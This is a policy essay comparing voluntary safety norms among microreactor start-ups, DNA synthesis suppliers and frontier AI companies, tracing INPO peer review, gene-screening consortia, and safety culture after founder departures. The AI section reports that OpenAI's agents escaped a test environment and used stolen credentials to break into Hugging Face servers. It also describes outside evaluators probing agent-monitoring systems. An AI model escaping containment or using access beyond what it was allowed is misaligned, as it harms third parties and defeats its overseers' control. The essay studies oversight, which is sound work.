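Four reactors reached criticality in time for the 4 July deadline. Antares was first, in early June, followed by Valar, Deployable Energy and then Aalo, 20 minutes into 4 July, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). None of the four companies was on the list of vendors that INPO gave Camacho in April. Of the four, only Antares and Valar had not replied to him.

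This does not mean the reactors were dangerous. Aalo ran its test at zero power, which means the reactor produced almost no heat and little radioactive waste. Nuclear News (2026) reported that Antares's test reactor had no equipment for removing heat or generating electricity. Valar's later produced tens of kilowatts of heat, still a tiny amount for a reactor. Tests like these are weak evidence of how a company would behave if safety threatened a large source of income.

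The companies are moving quickly towards more demanding operation. Aalo plans to power a data centre with a 10-megawatt reactor in 2027. The Department of Energy's related Launch Pad initiative took on 13 more projects in August, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *NRIC selects new Nuclear Energy Launch Pad participants to boost nuclear energy* (2026). POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five designs reached criticality between June and early November. But experts told Acharya and Tamborrino, in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (2026), that such reactors could be years from supplying much electricity.

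In early December, Radiant was loading fuel into Kaleidos, a reactor that fits in a shipping container and should generate about one megawatt of electricity. World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026) reports that the company plans to run it at full power for at least 150 hours without an operator intervening. Before authorising the start, the Department of Energy reviewed the reactor's construction, staff and procedures, interviewed operators and watched them rehearse emergencies. Radiant had missed the July deadline, which was the politically convenient date to start up. The review covered some of what an INPO team would examine, but it was a check before start-up, whereas INPO teams visit every two years.

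Radiant wants to build about 50 reactors a year. The United States has 96 in operation, so Radiant could exceed that number in two years, although each of its reactors would produce roughly a thousandth as much electricity as a large one. INPO could not send a team of borrowed engineers to each of them every two years.

### What the newcomers lack

INPO's members had several reasons to accept peer enforcement, and the start-ups share only some of them.

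| Condition | Utilities in INPO | Early Responsible Care | Pilot programme start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm's accident hurts everyone | Yes, through public opinion and shared liability | Yes, through public opinion | Partly, through public opinion |
| Other firms inspect each site | Yes | No | No |
| A firm that refuses pays for it | Yes, it could lose its insurance | Rarely | Not during testing |
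| A strong regulator backs up the peers | Yes, the NRC | Only on matters the law covered | The Department of Energy for tests, the NRC for commercial plants |

The start-ups' weaker shared interest may be the most lasting difference. The pool that makes operators pay for one another's accidents covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts, which excludes Aalo's 10-megawatt and Radiant's one-megawatt units. A start-up can also tell the public that its design is nothing like the old plants, hoping that people will not blame it for accidents at those plants. The established utilities may not be able to distance themselves from a start-up's accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Camacho in 2025 that such an accident could set the industry back decades. A utility with ten reactors might lose far more than the start-up's investors, but it has no right to inspect the start-up.

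Chief executives also need to care what their peers think of them. In Rees's account, a low rating was humiliating because everyone in the room agreed on what good operation looked like. *ANS Winter Conference* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that Isaiah Taylor, Valar's chief executive, praised the pilot programme for letting companies "learn by doing" and fail fast. That is a sensible way to develop a test reactor at almost no power, but if it became part of a company's lasting culture, its chief executive might not feel much shame at a poor rating from a utility engineer.

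The companies should face some of the missing pressure once they start selling electricity, because they will then need commercial insurance and commercial licences from the NRC. Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Many start-ups plan to run their own plants instead of selling them to utilities, and these companies already want INPO's help with training operators.

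However, the regulator's staff proposed a leaner system of inspection, partly in response to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens", according to an NRC paper. In *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a transcript of a conference session that March, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the high performance of existing plants and INPO's work gave him confidence in changes to the agency's programmes. This reasoning applies to utilities that INPO inspects, but it doesn't justify inspecting companies outside INPO less. Even for the utilities it is somewhat circular, because Peach Bottom's managers took INPO seriously only after the NRC had closed their plant.

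The NRC has also agreed to create a faster route to commercial approval for designs that the Department of Energy has authorised and tested, and says it will build on the department's work without repeating it. A start-up could therefore get a commercial licence before any other operator has inspected it, unless its insurer or the NRC requires an INPO inspection first.

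## How DNA suppliers' voluntary screening fared as the market grew

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA are less regulated than companies that run reactors, which need government permission to operate. Export controls and a few laws on dangerous pathogens apply to DNA suppliers, but no American law requires all of them to check what an order contains or who placed it. The largest suppliers have done these checks voluntarily for about twenty years, while prices fell and new suppliers entered the market.

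### Asilomar and the first biotechnology companies

In 1974, biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for moving genes from one organism into another. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. The safest work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

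The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, started that year. Its co-founder Herbert Boyer had signed the 1974 call for a halt.

Genentech and other early companies said they followed the guidelines, and they had several reasons to do so. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, none of which passed, and companies that already complied could argue that a law was unnecessary. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required everyone within its limits to follow the guidelines. Federal officials let Stanford and the University of California license their patents on the basic technique on condition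 that licensees followed the guidelines' containment standards. Many of the companies' scientists also came from universities where the guidelines were already routine.

Complying soon became easier as well. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Even before that, Genentech could avoid some restrictions on human genes by building its insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells. NIH had no power to inspect private laboratories, so the evidence that companies complied is largely their own statements and the plans some of them submitted for review. Firms that were not bound by the guidelines adopted them, but few had to give up much to do so, and only for a short time.

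### The first industry groups

A DNA synthesis company receives a genetic sequence as a computer file, builds the molecule and posts it to the customer. In 2002, researchers in New York State showed that they could make infectious poliovirus this way, without starting from a natural virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how suppliers responded. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first to screen its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens.

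In June 2006, a reporter for the Guardian bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed an industry group to agree on common practices. They wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for rules they considered sensible, having disliked a 2004 law on smallpox. The group worked out with the FBI how companies should report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

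Suppliers nearly settled on a weaker screening standard in 2009. An association of German companies had drafted a code that required human experts to examine doubtful orders. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a list of worrying sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two suppliers dropped the idea within months. That November, they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept the review by human experts. A handful of well-known companies dominated the market at the time, and criticism from peers was enough to defeat the cheaper standard.

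### What consortium members promise

The protocol has changed since 2009, but its main steps are the same:

- Software compares every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with at least one general genetic database.
- If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, investigate the customer further or refuse.
- The company identifies every customer and checks names against government lists. Customers who want DNA from a regulated pathogen have to explain what it is for, and the company verifies independently that they are legitimate.
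- The company keeps its screening records for eight years.

*Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) adds that consortium members warn each other about orders that cause significant concern. The consortium also helps applicants build a screening system and gives them a set of sequences to test it on. But it has no equivalent of INPO's visiting inspection teams, and a supplier that leaves does not lose its insurance.

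Several of the founding companies have since been sold. Blue Heron is now part of Eurofins Genomics, GeneArt belongs to Thermo Fisher, and Danaher bought IDT in 2018. Thermo Fisher and IDT stayed in the consortium, so the written commitment survived these sales. The shared protocol may have helped, because a new owner could stop screening only by breaking a public promise or leaving the group. But membership doesn't show how carefully the new owners screen.

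Some later entrants also adopted the screening norm. Twist Bioscience, founded in 2013, became one of the largest suppliers and an officer of the consortium. Diggans and Leproust, who worked there, report that the company arranged extensive attempts to get past its own screening and shared the results with other members. Doing so took effort and risked embarrassment, so it is better evidence of a safety culture than joining the consortium. The Chinese company BGI had joined by 2017, well before the US government gave suppliers any financial reason to screen.

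### How falling prices strain the norm

By 2017, the consortium had 11 members and about 80% of the market, according to DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (*Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, 2017). They warned that screening could make these companies uncompetitive. The price of DNA kept falling while the cost of screening an order stayed about the same, mostly because highly trained people had to judge the ambiguous matches.

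Suppose screening costs $5 an order. That is 2.5% of the price when the average order sells for $200, but 10% if the price falls to $50. A supplier that makes a $5 profit on each $50 order could double its profit by not screening, or could charge 10% less than a competitor that screens and still make $5. These numbers are invented, but Diggans and Leproust wrote from inside the industry that the economics "strongly dis-incentivize screening" for companies with thin margins or few orders, even with the consortium's help.

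Screening also takes time, and suppliers compete on speed. A legitimate researcher whose order matches a pathogen may have to wait while someone checks it, and may use another supplier next time. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026) that screening sometimes requires a company to turn away revenue. A supplier that skips screening may win the order instead.

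Some costs have fallen since these warnings. Suppliers can now use free screening software from SecureDNA, which began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. This helps small newcomers most, because they would otherwise have to build their own systems. Suppliers still have to pay experts to review doubtful orders.

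### How widely suppliers screen

Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, asked 56 suppliers and related organisations in autumn 2023 how they screened orders, and 18 answered. Fourteen of the 18 were consortium members and another was the consortium itself. Most treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. But no two seemed to screen in exactly the same way, and only seven regularly or randomly tested whether their procedures worked. Very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police or other authorities, although this had been part of the industry's plans since 2006.

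Three suppliers with their own screening databases said that screening was not too costly. The other established members noticed the cost, mainly in time, but many considered it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. Seven organisations passed at least some of the cost on to customers. Their competitors had therefore not yet forced them to choose between screening and staying in business.

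The study also found that new companies planned stricter screening, on average, than established ones. All four of the new companies had joined the consortium before they finished designing their procedures. This is encouraging evidence that later entrants can adopt a norm early, but the four were describing plans for businesses with few or no orders. They had also agreed to discuss security with a researcher, while most of the organisations Kane and Parker contacted had not. Companies that don't screen were probably the least likely to reply.

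Estimates for the whole market are rougher. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for mandatory screening, repeats an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, but does not explain how the experts arrived at it. The figure might be what remains after subtracting the consortium's 80% share of the market. That would assume that members screen every order and that other suppliers screen none, and both assumptions are doubtful.

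Counting suppliers instead of orders gives a much worse result. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, use a map compiled by IBBIS to show that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it. Both figures can be true if a few large companies that screen receive most of the orders. The share of orders describes what happens to a typical customer, but the number of suppliers matters more for a malicious one, who can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

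Zakaria and colleagues attribute much of the gap to countries that have no policy on screening, where suppliers may never have considered it. In the usual account of competition, by contrast, a newcomer knows the norm and rejects it to save money. A supplier that has never heard of screening might adopt it if given free software and a simple guide, but one that has rejected it will probably need a stronger reason.

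Consortium membership does not guarantee effective screening either. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies, 12 of them consortium members, filled orders that should have raised questions. The consortium called the test misleading. It said that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. If the suppliers did know of the connection, the test is weaker evidence of how they would treat an unknown customer. However, Zakaria and colleagues describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation, so published accounts disagree about whether the suppliers knew.

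### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

The US government left screening voluntary for most of this period. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that officials require common standards and make research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance, which they could update more easily than a law, and published it in 2010. Some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already adopted. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers complied with it. The report also noted that federally funded researchers made up a large share of American customers, so restricting where they could buy DNA would put strong pressure on suppliers.

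The White House adopted that idea in 2024. Its framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened, starting on 26 April 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to plan for screening beyond federally funded research. The officials missed the deadline, and for more than a year it was unclear which rules applied. In January 2026, Hovde and colleagues wrote that recipients of federal research money already had to buy from suppliers that screened. A few months later, Epstein and colleagues found a gap in policy and reported that researchers were confused about it.

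The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. A week later the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, published *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which explains how the policy differs from the 2024 framework. Suppliers will have to screen orders with systems that a federal standards agency has verified, instead of merely declaring that they screen. The agency will also test suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

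These are stronger checks than the consortium has ever had, but like the guidelines that followed Asilomar, they apply only to federally funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only privately funded customers can carry on as before. A future president can also change the policy.

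Two bills would cover the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require anyone selling synthetic DNA or desktop DNA-making machines in the United States to screen orders and verify the buyers of dangerous sequences. The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither had passed by mid-November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is urging sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress.

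The European Union may act first. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to adopt a law in 2027 that would make screening compulsory for anyone selling synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

### Why suppliers ask for a law

Established suppliers now support compulsory screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for it, along with scientists, security experts and the heads of several AI companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Gammack, who also signed, argues that one supplier's failure can undo everyone else's work, and that AI will make dangerous sequences harder to recognise.

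Public safety and commercial interest both support this position. Epstein and colleagues write that everyone in the industry knows how badly a disaster involving synthetic DNA would damage future sales. One supplier's failure could hurt all the others, as is true of nuclear utilities, but DNA suppliers have little power over a careless competitor. A law would give them some power through the government. It could also protect them from lawsuits by defining what counts as adequate screening.

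A law would also cost established suppliers less than their competitors, because they already screen and large suppliers can spread the cost over more orders. If a compliance team costs $500,000 a year, it adds 50 cents to each order at a company that fills a million orders a year, and $50 at one that fills 10,000. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench large suppliers for this reason.

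Hovde and colleagues reply that free software keeps screening costs low and that small companies mostly sell difficult, expensive DNA, for which screening adds little to the cost. They say that economies of scale in manufacturing already keep newcomers out of the bulk market, where about four companies control much of the business. This suggests that a law would do little extra harm to competition there, but a newcomer with a cheaper manufacturing method would still have to pay for the reviewers. Hovde and colleagues also argue that a law could have the advantage of moving American orders away from Chinese suppliers that don't meet the standard. That could make Americans safer, and it would also benefit the American suppliers' shareholders.

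Suppliers sacrifice little when they ask for a rule that burdens competitors more than themselves. Their years of voluntary screening are better evidence that they care about safety, although fear of lawsuits and regulation also contributed to the screening. Gammack's proposal is also evidence, because the audits and penalties he wants could expose mistakes at his own company. A supplier that only wanted to keep newcomers out would probably prefer expensive paperwork that it could be sure of completing.

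The consortium could have begun outside audits without waiting for Congress. Diggans and Leproust noted in 2019 that, under an earlier proposal, members were to test their procedures regularly or let outsiders audit them. Yet most of the organisations Kane and Parker interviewed four years later did no regular testing. Members may have been less committed than their public statements suggest. They may also have been reluctant to add a cost that suppliers outside the consortium would not have to pay. Members say a law would solve that problem.

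## Founder departures and spin-offs at AI companies

Some DNA suppliers kept their screening commitments after larger companies bought them. There are few similar cases among AI companies, because they are young and most still have a founder in charge. But they have lost founders at very different rates, so researchers can compare what each company gave up for safety before and after the departures.

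| Company | Founders | How many remained | Who led it then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | 11 | 3 in August 2024 | Sam Altman, a founder |
| Anthropic (2021) | 7 | 7 in October 2026 | Dario Amodei, a founder |
| Inflection (2022) | 3 | 1, on the board, from March 2024 | Sean White, a newcomer |
| xAI (2023) | 12 | 6 or fewer by February 2026 | Elon Musk, a founder |

If founder turnover means founders giving up control, only Inflection has clearly had it. OpenAI lost most of its founders, but one of them still runs it.

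### OpenAI's founders and the 2023 board crisis

Many of OpenAI's founders left long before it was famous. Siegler lists Vicki Cheung and Andrej Karpathy as leaving in 2017, and Durk Kingma and Elon Musk in 2018. By August 2024, only three of the eleven founders remained, according to Fortune (2024). Sherwood News named them as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba, and noted that turnover among the rest of the staff was low. Altman is still chief executive. Brockman was taking a larger role in running the company in August 2026, as several other senior executives left before an expected share sale, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

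OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept control when the company began taking investors' money. The board was supposed to be able to put the mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), it later emerged that the board believed he had given it "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and regretted it within days.

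Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them all. Altman returned after five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat. A review concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

The letter is weak evidence of what the staff thought about safety, because the board had told them almost nothing about its reasons and many of them were about to sell shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion. But the episode is strong evidence that the board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive was ineffective as a safeguard when nearly all the staff were ready to leave with him.

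### The safety teams OpenAI closed

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, which it could otherwise have used for products. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, and both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share.

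If that report is right, OpenAI was breaking the promise while the co-founder responsible for it was still there, so his departure can't have caused the shortfall. Losing his board seat in 2023 may have made it harder for him to object, however. Another co-founder, John Schulman, took over much of the work and left for Anthropic three months later.

OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several other safety teams. In October 2024 it disbanded a group that studied readiness for advanced AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the six or seven members to similar work elsewhere in the company (Çıtak, 2026). Stan (2026) reports that in July it merged safety into research as its head of safety left.

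The most disputed case is the Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another job the following summer, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

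Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, but they partly disagree about whether that still counts as a team. Microsoft made a similar change to its central security group in 2014. This arrangement can make it unclear who is responsible for risks that span subjects, such as a model that helps with both hacking and biology.

Whether anyone at a company can stop a launch matters more than its organisation chart, which is poor evidence of what the company would give up for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of nine companies by outside experts, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its internal safety advisory group. While they keep that ability, whether OpenAI stops a launch over safety concerns depends on what Altman and his colleagues are willing to give up, however many safety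 teams the company has.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had fired both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

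OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish details.

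The researchers gave different explanations. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, but nobody had acted on the request. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking to the press and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

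Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence OpenAI has kept private. Both could be true, since someone could break a rule on confidential information while doing work the company had asked for. The effect on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe than on who is right. They know that the company dismissed METR's main contact, who says it had a security guard walk him out of the building.

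David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation two days after the news broke. He argued in the Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thought OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care, and he blamed its culture rather than a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that OpenAI was pausing training at the time. A pause is expensive, so it counts in the company's favour, but it came less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under unusual scrutiny.

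### Outside testing at OpenAI

While it was losing safety staff, OpenAI allowed more outside testing than most competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because a variety of outside groups test its models. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave early versions to testers that included American and British government institutes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that some testers had access for two to three weeks, and that some could use versions without safety filters or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documentation from five developers and found that GPT-5's had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation.

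This testing takes real effort and can embarrass the company, but testers who examine a finished model learn little about how its developer behaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found that none of 12 companies, including OpenAI, had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

An embedded assessment gives outsiders access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved.

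In September, Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators permanently, and Altman then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The three researchers feared that their dismissal would end or narrow METR's work at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors, so its work continued, but the assessors' access was narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

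OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise, which seems fair. The change in OpenAI's safety culture since its founders began leaving has been mixed. The company is more open to outsiders than it was in 2023, but many of the insiders best placed to object to a launch have gone.

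### What Anthropic's founders took with them

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 after disagreeing with its approach to safety and other matters. An early decision suggests that they took a stricter norm with them. By the summer of 2022 they had a working chatbot but held it back, partly because they feared starting a race, according to a 2024 Time profile. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained hundreds of millions of users. Few AI companies have made a clearer sacrifice for safety, although Anthropic released its own chatbot, Claude, four months after ChatGPT.

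Since the split, Anthropic has influenced OpenAI. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Anthropic also made its pledge on embedded evaluators first, though OpenAI's version was weaker in practice. A company can therefore copy a norm from a competitor even if neither has power over the other, at least when the press and the public are comparing them.

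All seven founders were still involved when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The filing addresses founder turnover more directly than most, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders hold that share through a joint company and keep its vote even if they give away their other shares. The arrangement ends once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

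Up to four founders could therefore leave without loosening the group's control at all, but a fifth departure would end it. If each founder has a chance p of still being there after ten years, and they leave independently, the chance that fewer than three remain is

(1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶ + 21p²(1 − p)⁵

OpenAI went from eleven founders to three in under nine years, a loss of about 14% a year. If Anthropic's founders left at that rate, each would have a 22% chance of still being there after ten years, and the chance that the founders lose control within that time would be about 81%. At 5% a year, those chances would be 60% and about 10%. Both estimates assume that founders leave independently, which is not realistic. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI at around the same time, and a serious dispute could again lead several of them to leave at once.

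After that, the founders' norms would depend mainly on the trust. Its power has no end date, though it can be amended. The trustees own no stock, so they have less reason to favour a quick launch. But OpenAI's board also had the formal power to choose the company's leaders, and in 2023 employees and the largest investor pressured it into reinstating Sam Altman within five days of firing him. Anthropic's trustees have never publicly overruled the founders, so nobody knows whether the staff would accept such a decision.

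Anthropic has kept all its founders, but in February 2026 it weakened its pledge to pause development, a change that departures can't easily explain. The company held to another principle that month, at the expense of an important customer. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government told its agencies to stop using the company's products.

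Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. His statement is some evidence that Anthropic employees can still voice alarming opinions. It is also evidence that people who take the danger very seriously are helping to build technology that some critics think the company should not be building.

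### xAI and Inflection

xAI is also partly a spin-off from OpenAI, because Musk co-founded both. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. He registered xAI that same month. OpenAI has thus produced one spin-off that began with a stricter approach to safety and another that began with a looser one, as might be expected when founders leave because they disagree.

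In May 2024, xAI signed the Seoul commitments. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version, and finished it that August. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without the safety report that competitors usually publish. Only a few of the company's twelve founders had left by then. Another founder, Igor Babuschkin, left that August and started an investment firm that would support AI safety research. At least three more had left by February 2026, when a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using information gathered up to June 2026, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

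The departures probably did not help safety at xAI, but they can't explain much of its record, because the company was already slow to test and document its models when most of its founders were there. Musk controlled xAI throughout, including after SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026. If the founders left an imprint, it seems to be Musk's preference for speed and for models with few restrictions, and that preference has survived very well.

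Inflection is a better test of whether safety culture survives founder turnover. It made the chatbot Pi and was one of seven companies to sign the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight months later, two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, moved to Microsoft with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, stayed on the board.

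The new management did not repudiate the founders' promises, and it signed the Seoul commitments two months after the founders left. But it turned the company towards software for businesses and stopped competing to build the most capable models, so the White House promises about frontier models no longer required much of it. At Seoul it had promised to publish a safety framework, but it was not among the twelve companies with one on METR's list in December 2025. The commitments had little effect mainly because the company had lost the people who could build frontier models. A company that replaced its founders but kept its engineers might behave quite differently.

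It is hard to tell what Suleyman and Simonyan brought to Microsoft. Microsoft had itself signed the White House commitments, and although it published a safety framework in 2025, it was already planning to manage these risks before the two arrived.

### Newer spin-offs

*The OpenAI mafia* counts 18 start-ups founded by former OpenAI employees. Many of them sell applications or robots and would have little use for a frontier safety framework. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines might need one, but neither was on METR's list of companies with such frameworks in December 2025.

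Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. This commitment is costlier than those in most safety frameworks because it gives up years of revenue. It is also hard to check because outsiders have no product to test. Daniel Gross, one of the three founders, left for Meta in 2025. Later that year, Sutskever said in an interview that the plan might change because there was value in letting the public see powerful AI earlier.

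Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. Its founders included Schulman and Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI. The company promised to prevent misuse of its models and to share methods for building safe systems. Its first product, released that October, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models. This is useful to researchers and to anyone who wants to remove a model's safeguards, so the company has to decide which customers to trust. Several founders had returned to OpenAI by January 2026.

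The lack of a safety framework was weak evidence of carelessness in 2025, because neither company had released a frontier model. But a framework is easiest to write before the work could delay a launch. Anthropic published its framework within months of releasing its first chatbot, though its founders had less money and no existing framework to copy.

### Do departures cause the change?

In the cases with usable dates, companies often changed their conduct before people left. OpenAI had reportedly withheld promised computing power before Sutskever and Leike resigned over the company's direction, and xAI was late with its safety framework before most of its founders left. People who care about safety seem to leave partly because a company has already changed, so departures may be more a sign of past decisions than a cause of future ones.

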